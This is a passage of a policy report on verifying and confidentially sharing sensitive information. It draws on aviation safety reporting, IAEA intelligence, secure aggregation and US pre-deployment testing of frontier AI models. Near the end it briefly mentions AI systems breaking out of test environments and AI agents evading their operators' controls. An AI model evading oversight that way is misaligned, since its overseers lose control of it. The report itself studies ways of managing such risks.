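A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outsiders need to inspect it. But such plants are few and are separate from most military activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. Satellites, by contrast, were much more widely used by the 1980s. A spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also disable one, but inspecting the spacecraft could reveal how a country's forces gathered intelligence and communicated.

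Technologies in wide civilian use can still be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, even though almost every modern economy depends on the chemical industry. Companies helped shape the rules to protect their trade secrets. Governments may have been able to accept the arrangement because chemical weapons had only a narrow military role.

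### Checking AI declarations between states

By these two tests, AI looks like a very poor candidate for inspection. Military and civilian systems can use the same chips and models, and armies and businesses are adopting AI widely. Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but they are more hopeful about an agreement not to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that building it would require enormous data centres, which other states could see from outside and distinguish from those used for most civilian AI work. States could also keep the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those that run AI for the armed forces, so that inspectors at a training site would learn less about military operations.

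They also argue that verification need not be perfect, because both sides would prefer restraint to a dangerous race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. By their reasoning, a state that races alone should get 2 and the other 0, although their printed table reverses these two payoffs. With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But if a state thought racing alone was worth 12, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. The case for imperfect verification therefore depends on both governments believing that even the winner of a race would be in great danger.

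Daley, writing twenty months later, is less confident that states can separate the information inspectors need from the information they must not see. The same group of computers may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

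Separate sites would reduce some of this exposure, but would not protect a laboratory's own methods. They would also create the problem that Saddam's palaces posed in Iraq, because a state could train a forbidden model in military data centres that were closed to inspectors. Rivals would then need another way to confirm that the computers there were too few, or unsuitable, to train one.

Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance but could still carry it out. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that were hard to falsify, and a joint body would compare the records with lists of chips. No such agreement exists, although Trump said in November 2026 that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good. Daley doubts that a country in the lead would join if it expected its lead to give it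 a lasting advantage.

Several kinds of evidence could support such declarations, each with gaps:

| Claim to check | Possible evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A country has declared its large data centres | Satellite images, power use, chip sales | Smaller or hidden sites, and what the chips are doing |
| A training run stayed below a computing limit | Usage records, cryptographic proof from the chips | Undeclared chips, or a run split between sites |
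| A model produced a particular test result | Cryptographic proof of which model took which test | Stronger models that nobody declared, or weak testing |

In one proposal for the second row, published in 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give a verifier a record of the training, and the verifier would check that the fingerprints matched it. This could show that the declared training took place on those chips, but it would not account for unregistered chips.

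Computing is also only a rough measure of capability. More efficient methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, and a finished model can become more capable when given more computing time for each answer. A state could therefore honestly report a training run below the limit and still gain a capability the limit was meant to catch. Checking test results would measure capability more directly, but proof that a model took a test cannot show that the developer tried hard to bring out its best performance.

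Demonstrations so far fall well short of what two rival states would need. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the leakage of unnecessary information in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it does not show a whole system would withstand a hostile government. Secure aggregation could hide individual figures, but a series of totals might still reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from data it hands over today.

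Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears what its rival could infer will provide less data. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement there can demand more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Daley recommends that governments and companies start testing verification tools together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this with tools for detecting nuclear tests, developing methods that the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted, but their work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

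## Confidential reporting and pooled figures in aviation, cybersecurity and nuclear safeguards

An outside inspector can help rival states only if both believe it is impartial and can keep secrets. American aviation has had such a body for 50 years. Pilots and airlines report their own mistakes to a trusted intermediary, a third party that controls what rivals, regulators or the public learn from the reports.

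### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

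The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme the following year. The FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked NASA, which studies aviation but cannot punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding since April 1976.

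Each report form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA's analysts can use to call the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, sends it back and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else in the report that could identify a person or company. They send urgent warnings to whoever can fix the problem, and add selected reports to a public database.

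Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator does not ask NASA for the reports and cannot use them to punish anyone. If a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and a controller sees it on radar, the FAA can still investigate, because it learned of the violation from another source. But if the pilot can use the returned strip to show that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it finds that the pilot broke the rules.

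This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or incidents that show the pilot to be unqualified. It is also unavailable to anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Since the FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, a pilot can normally benefit only once in five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

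A federal regulation bans using reports for punishment, but the waiver is a policy that the FAA could change more easily. Reporters therefore rely partly on the system's reputation. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

Reporting has grown from about 400 reports a month in the early years to about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087, according to NASA. The total since the program began now exceeds 2.3 million. NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half of the February reports. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, roughly one for every 250 reports.

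These figures show that people are willing to report, but not how often mistakes happen. Reports could rise because flying has become more dangerous, because there are more flights, or because filing has become easier. The waiver may also affect which incidents people report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to obtain it. They have less to gain by filing when the FAA is unlikely to find out about the mistake otherwise.

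### Why competing airlines pool their flight data

Pilots report only what they notice and choose to disclose, whereas an aircraft's recorders capture its speed, height and position throughout a flight. Since 2007 American airlines have pooled recorder data and crew reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, stores the airlines' data with identities removed.

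Seven airlines signed agreements at the start, according to ASIAS, although MITRE says four initially agreed to share data. MITRE later counted 46 airlines, which carried out more than 99 per cent of US airline operations. More than 220 operators have now joined, including private and helicopter operators.

The airlines share control over how the data is used. A board with members from government and industry must authorise each study, and participants may use the results only to improve safety. These rules address the fear that a competitor could use an airline's data in advertising or that the FAA could use it to build a case against the airline. MITRE also had to convince the airlines that it could keep their data anonymous and find safety problems the airlines could act on.

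In return, participants learn about risks they could not identify from their own records. The NBAA, a trade group for business aviation, notes that many operators do not fly enough to understand their own risks. If a dangerous event happens once in 100,000 flights, an airline with 20,000 flights a year will see it about once in five years, while a pool covering 10 million flights will contain about 100 cases. Each airline can also compare itself with an anonymous industry average. Because ASIAS shares its results with participants, an airline that does not join misses some of the benefit, which reduces free riding.

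The pooled data has led to specific changes. In 2022, after ASIAS helped analyse the risk of mid-air collisions at Denver, the airport adopted an approach to one runway that was angled three degrees away from traffic for the neighbouring runway. An airline looking just at its own flights would have seen only a small part of the problem.

MITRE says ASIAS has dramatically improved commercial aviation safety, but the programme's overall effect is hard to measure. In autumn 2007, just as ASIAS was starting, an industry and government team reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83 per cent over the previous decade. Most of the best-known improvement therefore came before airlines pooled their data in this way.

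### Intelligence about other states

Governments face a different problem when they have evidence that another state is breaking an agreement. Publishing it may put pressure on the violator, but may also reveal how the government got the evidence. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in their 2020 book *Secrets in Global Governance*. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders realised that the sites were being watched and had the graves destroyed.

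A government could publish its conclusion without the source, but other states know it has an interest in the outcome and cannot judge an accusation without evidence. Sharing the evidence only with close allies protects it better, but those allies may not have enough votes to act. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help stop the programme, but they kept the information private.

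Governments can share evidence they don't want to publish with an international organisation, if it can protect secrets. A few cleared officials check the evidence against other sources and publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. Secrecy does not have to be perfect. If publishing a satellite photograph would do a government 8 units of harm through lost intelligence and 5 units of good through pressure on a rival, it will keep the photograph to itself. If giving the photograph to an organisation reduces the expected harm to 2, sharing becomes worthwhile even though it might leak. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected certain states to break into his organisation's computers, but used its system anyway because it kept most others out.

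The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one of the main cases in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019). Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

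This is good evidence that confidentiality matters, but its effect is hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson compare periods before and after confidentiality reforms, and argue that the end of the Cold War made reform at the IAEA politically possible. But that change could also have made governments more willing to share intelligence regardless of the reform, as could the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the agency's inspectors.

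The IAEA can do more with a tip than most organisations because it has its own inspectors. At a closed meeting in February 1993, its governing board viewed American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and called for inspections there. Confidentiality had brought the agency this evidence, but North Korea refused to let inspectors into the sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

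Relying on governments' intelligence can also damage the agency's reputation. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described how the IAEA had shifted its focus to finding secret activities while many member states did not follow what was changing. In November 2012, the Associated Press published a leaked graph that its sources presented as evidence of Iranian work on a nuclear weapon, and physicists soon found an error in it. Iran had already complained that it could not see all the documents behind the accusations against it. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both national agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

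Confidentiality also gives well-informed states influence over whom the agency investigates. They can pass on evidence about rivals and withhold evidence about allies, and nobody else will know what is missing. Carnegie and Carson also expect states to keep quiet about their own violations, however well an organisation protects secrets. Their findings therefore concern what governments report about others, and give little reason to expect a state to report a dangerous capability of its own.

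### Calculating an average without seeing the figures

Companies that suffer cyberattacks could learn from one another's losses, but they fear damage to their reputations and do not want competitors to know their weaknesses. They may also distrust an intermediary, because attackers could steal the data it collects. Secure aggregation avoids this problem by computing a total or average from several parties' private figures without revealing any party's figure to the others.

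de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, presented a system of this kind developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its first trial involved seven large companies with an average of 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Dark Reading's *Multiparty Encryption Allows Companies to Solve Security-Data Conundrum* reports results for six companies and does not explain the difference.

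The companies listed their security measures, their losses from attacks over two years, and the failures that had led to each loss. They encrypted this information before sending it to a central server, which added up the figures without decrypting them. The result was also encrypted, and decrypting it required every company's secret key. The companies agreed to decrypt only the result.

The trial covered 50 incidents. The costliest failures, each accounting for more than $1 million in losses, were in stopping malicious software, blocking unauthorised network connections, and managing logs of activity on company systems. Every company had said that it blocked unauthorised connections, and the calculation could not show whether this defence had worked poorly or some companies were wrong about having it.

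Fifty incidents at a few large, sophisticated companies are too few to show how much a particular defence is worth. The MIT team hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies to estimate the cost of each kind of failure. The trial was also quite basic. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), which proposes a more elaborate system, reports that SCRAM could only count and add, that staff had to enter the data by hand on isolated computers, and that one company's wrongly formatted data affected the analysis.

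Another method of secure aggregation splits each figure into random pieces. Suppose firms A, B and C have losses of 40, 60 and 80. They agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, so 1,040 becomes 40. Each firm picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, then chooses a third so the three add up to its own figure. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other firms.

| Firm | Figure | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
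|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 312 | 455 | 273 |
| B | 60 | 128 | 709 | 223 |
| C | 80 | 641 | 90 | 349 |
| Sum of the pieces each firm holds | | 81 | 254 | 845 |

Each firm adds the three pieces it holds and announces the sum. These sums total 1,180, and dropping the thousand leaves 180, so the average is 60. Firm A has seen one random piece of B's figure and one of C's, and neither piece reveals anything about the figure it came from. But A can subtract its own 40 from the total and learn that the other two figures add up to 140. It cannot tell whether they are 60 and 80 or 70 each.

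### What secure aggregation cannot do

In a race between two parties, each can work out the other's figure from the average. If A has 40 and learns that the average is 60, it knows that B has 80. With three parties, two can combine their figures to work out the third's. Recalculating the average when a newcomer joins can also expose the newcomer's figure. If a fourth firm joins and the average rises from 60 to 65 while the original three figures stay the same, the total has gone from 180 to 260, so the newcomer must have 80.

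Better encryption does not fix these weaknesses, because they lie in what the result reveals. In his 2024 MIT thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty showed that the project's published totals could disclose sensitive information about individual companies. He proposed protecting small groups by adding random noise to the answers or reporting summaries of similar values. Both methods reduce accuracy somewhat, and in a group of three or four, the noise needed may make the answer useless.

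Keeping the figures secret also does not ensure that they are true. If A enters 10 when its real figure is 40, the others learn that the average is 50. A knows that it left out 30, so it can work out the true average of 60 while its competitors are misled. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which describes a similar method for large computer networks, assumes that nobody will enter false data, although some participants may try to discover what others entered. Stronger methods can protect private figures even when some participants break the rules, but checking that the figures are true requires something outside the calculation, such as an inspection.

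An average can also hide the most important figure. Losses of 5, 5 and 170 have the same average as losses of 40, 60 and 80. In a technology race, an average could conceal whether the competitors are close or one is far ahead. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the size of that gap largely determined whether disclosure made the race safer.

Secure computation can also produce results other than averages. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) describes banks jointly calculating their risk of large losses without revealing their investments. Competitors could likewise calculate whether any of them is above an agreed danger level and learn only yes or no. A yes would reveal that an outlier exists, but it would also start a search for it. With three competitors, any one below the level would know that at least one of the other two was above it.

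### Opening reports only when everyone has filed

Some companies that SCRAM's developers approached wanted to see the first results before contributing data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. Waiting is cautious, but it leaves the early risk to other companies, and there would be no results if every company waited.

Under conditional release, an intermediary keeps all reports sealed until everyone has filed. In the earlier free-riding example, each of ten actors gains 1 from every report and loses 4 when others read its own. The table shows what one actor in that example receives with and without conditional release.

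| The other nine | Normal rule: report | Normal rule: stay silent | Conditional release: report | Conditional release: stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine report | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Eight report | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under conditional release, if the other nine have filed, a participant that stays silent gets a payoff of 0 instead of 6, because no reports are opened. If any of the others hasn't filed, the participant loses nothing by filing, because its own report stays sealed.

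In practice, preparing a report takes work even if nobody reads it. If this work accounts for 1 of the 4, an actor that files when another does not ends up with −1. Filing is then worthwhile only if the actor thinks the chance that all the others will file is above one in seven. Conditional release has turned free riding into an assurance problem, but an easier one than in the earlier example, where the chance had to be above 40 per cent.

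Requiring every report also gives each participant a veto. The intermediary could avoid that by opening the reports once eight have arrived. But if it publishes them, an actor can again stay silent and get 9 when the others file. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to show the reports only to those who filed, and they would have to keep them secret.

Conditional release does not help when an actor would rather have no exchange at all. Suppose the leader would gain 10 from seeing the others' reports but lose 12 by revealing its own, because its rivals would catch up. A full exchange would leave it with −2, so it would do better by not filing, which makes the exchange fail and leaves it with 0.

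An actor could also submit an empty or false report to open the other nine, gaining 9 while giving up nothing. The intermediary therefore has to check that each report is complete and reasonably accurate before it opens any of them to the participants. It may have to read the reports to do this, which makes it a more valuable target for spies and requires the participants to trust it more.

The intermediary must also keep the reports sealed if one is missing, even when others want to see the rest. A government might demand the reports, a court might order their release, or a sealed report might describe an immediate danger. NASA handles urgent hazards by removing identities and sending a warning at once. An intermediary using conditional release would need a similar exception, narrow enough that participants did not fear it would be used to unseal every report.

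SCRAM's keys reduce the need to trust one organisation, because the server cannot open the result until every company uses its key. But encryption cannot force a company to do so, and one that expects to dislike the result could contribute its data and then refuse. The system also has to stop the last company from seeing the result first and withholding it from the others.

### From accident reports to capability reports

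An intermediary works well for accident reports because it can remove the details that harm the reporter and keep those that help everyone else. Pilots need to know that an instruction near Dulles is easy to misunderstand, but not who misunderstood it. In a capability report, the details that harm the reporter may be the ones rivals most want. If a competitor needs to know who is ahead and by how much, removing the names makes the report much less useful.

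Anonymity is also easier to protect in a large group. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so a report without a name could have come from many of them. When only two or three laboratories can build a particular system, a description of the system may reveal which laboratory the report came from.

The incentives to tell the truth differ too. A pilot has little reason to invent a near miss, and airlines' flight data comes from instruments, but a state or company in a race may want to exaggerate or hide its strength. The FAA can offer pilots protection in return for reports because it has the power to punish them. No authority has comparable power over rival nuclear states, so their reward for reporting would have to come from somewhere else. Governments do have such power over companies, so the aviation model may suit companies under one regulator better than rival states.

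Competitors sometimes share data on how well the products they sell perform. In 2018 American regulators and carmakers agreed to a trial programme, also run by MITRE, that pooled data on crashes and vehicle equipment. Its first study was on how much automatic emergency braking reduced crashes. Carmakers compete partly on such features, so this data is more commercially sensitive than reports of pilots' mistakes. But the programme studied cars already on the road, so the companies did not have to reveal what they were developing.

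Even in aviation, cooperation can fail when safety information affects competition. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The software played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. A full account might have led the FAA to require more expensive pilot training, which would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines that could buy a rival Airbus model. When ASIAS examined data on the 737 MAX in 2019, after the first crash, Boeing had already been withholding important information about the design for years.

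The aviation model is therefore more likely to work for incidents whose causes can be described without revealing a valuable capability. A laboratory could report that a faulty alarm delayed its response to a leak, for instance, without describing its research. It would be harder to report that an AI system had broken out of a test environment, because an account detailed enough to help others could also reveal how capable the system was.

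To share information about capabilities themselves, an intermediary might do better to answer one narrow question than to circulate reports. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, each company needs to know whether its rival has started racing, but not the rival's methods or test results. An intermediary could watch both companies and announce only that one had broken the agreed pace. It would need enough access to detect secret work, and both companies would have to believe it when it reported nothing.

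## AI companies reporting to the United States government

The leading American AI companies let the US government test new models before release, a practice known as pre-deployment evaluation. Government staff can try the model themselves, so they rely less on the company's honesty than they would with a written declaration. Companies can also show the government what a model can do without telling competitors. But no federal law requires companies to take part, and the public learns little about the results.

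### Testing by CAISI

The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. It had renegotiated both by 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the agreements as covering every major American laboratory.

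Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. The public version may refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing it would mostly show how well the refusals work. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

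Testing gives the government a better check than readers of arms or laboratory declarations have, but only on the models it receives. The company decides which model to hand over and when, so good results on one model do not show whether the company is using a stronger one internally.

CAISI has published some of its findings, including reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models in late 2024 and on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. The May announcement set no rule about publishing. A month later, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Senator Ted Budd raised the reported halt in a letter (Office of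 Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

The pause lasted well beyond the summer. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the center more money and attention. The center also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

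CAISSI has still published work on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft. Such a guide helps other testers but contains no information about a particular company's model. And as long as CAISSI publishes no results for any model, the lack of results for one of them puts no pressure on companies to disclose.

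### The order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for early access to the strongest models. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

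The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The process for measuring models is classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who are meant to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

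The government's 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, who may receive it well before the public does. If partners had the model for a month, the government could see it 60 days before the public. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release. Gizmodo mentions an earlier draft with a 90-day window.

The order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models, so a company can decline to take part and still release its model. The designation covers only cyber capabilities, whereas CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be designated.

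The order shifted this work towards the intelligence agencies. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. The NSA has long experience protecting secrets and knows a great deal about cyberattacks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might see a model with a dangerous skill as a tool as well as a threat.

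### The unpublished framework

The White House met the 1 August deadline but did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies in the process would learn the details. Axios expected the framework to contain the rules on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure that the order had called for. Nobody outside the process can confirm this or tell whether the trusted partners include foreign governments.

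The list of participants is also secret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia sent representatives to discuss the framework with officials in August, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards (Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but did not say which companies had joined (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)).

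In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or even say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". This selective disclosure is useful evidence that OpenAI took part, but outsiders cannot find out what the testers thought of the model or whether other companies submitted theirs without saying so.

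### What a company gains and loses

A company that takes part can influence the rules. The order required agencies to design the framework with developers, and a threshold agreed in private could later become the basis for a law. A company also gets a second opinion on its model, so it can learn about a dangerous flaw before release instead of from an attacker. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that CAISI's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own testing.

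Government business is another incentive to report. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described companies pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts. The NSA is also a possible customer. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) explained that the agency wanted access partly to buy the best AI technology more quickly. A company may therefore want the NSA to find its model harmless in testing but still powerful enough to buy.

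The most visible drawback of reporting is delay. Thirty days is a long time when a rival may release a better model, although a company can lose little time by running its own final tests during those weeks. A leak could do much more harm, because a stolen copy without safeguards would be more dangerous than the public version. If government testers warned a company about a danger that later harmed someone, a court might also treat the warning as proof that the company knew about the danger.

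Companies also have to consider what else the government might do with their information. The order calls for restrictions on how the information is used, but outsiders cannot see what restrictions the agencies adopted. By contrast, before filing a report, pilots can read the FAA's promise not to use it to punish them. A company invited into the framework can presumably read the terms, but it still has to trust that a later administration will honour them.

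Suppose a company's federal contracts are worth 100, and refusing to take part in the tests would raise its chance of losing them by 20 percentage points. Refusing then has an expected cost of 20. If taking part costs 10 in delay and adds a 2 per cent chance of a leak costing 300, the expected cost of taking part is 16, so the company takes part. If refusing raised the chance of losing the contracts by only 10 points, the company would refuse unless it valued the tests at more than 6. A company with no federal contracts would refuse unless it valued the tests at more than 16.

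### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

Critics argue that companies have less choice than the order suggests. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that companies can choose whether to hand over access, but not whether the NSA designates their models, and that they cannot see or contest the test it uses. The Next Web argued that the secret thresholds and the 30-day window amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but stressed how much government machinery it creates.

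Koopman is right about designation, but designation has no automatic legal consequence. The NSA would also find it hard to measure an unreleased model without the developer's help. A company that refused to help could expect the agency to test the public version later, when a 30-day preview would be pointless.

AI companies face political pressure to report to the government. In June the White House urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). The government has also shown it can hurt a company that refuses a request. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company declined to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. That spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations early access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, partly on national security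 grounds.

But neither dispute was about refusing a test. Anthropic had agreed to government testing in 2024, and its cooperation did not protect it from the Pentagon. Meta's position in June shows that a large company could stay out for a while, and there is no public record of a penalty for doing so. "Voluntary in name only" is therefore an overstatement on the present evidence. A company can legally refuse, but one that depends on federal contracts has good reason to fear the consequences. The secrecy around participation makes it hard to know whether any company has refused.

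### An earlier proposal for warning defenders

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, proposed a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw often tells the people who can repair it before telling the public.

In the proposal, a "finder", such as an AI developer or an outside researcher, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator in the government. Some reports could be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. For example, evidence that a model could break into power stations might go to cybersecurity officials and grid operators, and evidence that it could help design a virus might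 go to health agencies. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes widespread.

Several pieces of this system now exist, mostly for cybersecurity:

| Part of the proposal | Closest arrangement in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finders report capabilities | Developers submit models to CAISSI or under the June framework | The arrangements are built for developers, not outside researchers |
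| A coordinator assesses the reports | CAISSI and the NSA test models | Two bodies share the work, and the NSA's designations cover only cyber capabilities |
| Defenders receive warnings | A federal clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws, and trusted partners get early access to models | The order creates no equivalent for biological or chemical dangers |

The June order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse with other agencies. The clearinghouse handles individual software flaws, while the 2024 proposal was about the capabilities of models. A defender such as a bank can repair a flaw it learns about, but if it learns that a new model will soon find hundreds, it can hire staff and replace old systems in advance.

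The government has since added a channel for reporting failures. In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. But a company loses no legal protection if it doesn't report an incident, and the practices offer nothing like the FAA's waiver for pilots who report.

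### What the law compels companies to reveal

State and European laws impose some duties that the federal government does not. They apply mainly to developers of the largest models.

| Law | What companies must reveal to the public | What they must reveal to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risk assessments for models used internally, both to the state's emergency office |
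| New York, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents within 72 hours, to a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| European Union, since August 2025 | A summary of the data used to train a model | Notice that a model has crossed a computing threshold, serious incidents, and technical documents on request, to the European Commission's AI Office |

California requires companies to report on their internal models, which addresses the deployment lag because the state can learn about a danger before a company releases anything. But the company sends only a summary of its own assessments, which the emergency office may be unable to check. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, and the incident reports stay confidential. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents, much as NASA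 does for aviation, but anonymity will be hard to protect because there are so few large developers.

None of these laws requires a company to submit each new model for government testing before release, although the European Commission can demand access to a model during an investigation. The voluntary American arrangements therefore let officials examine a model's capabilities more closely than the laws do, but the laws also cover companies that would rather not report.

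### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI testing in May, did not sign.

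Most of the reporting under the accord happens inside the companies. Employees monitor the models, an outside auditor checks the controls, and a board committee reviews whether the company complies. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this.

On 3 December officials and companies set dates for the first steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

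| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

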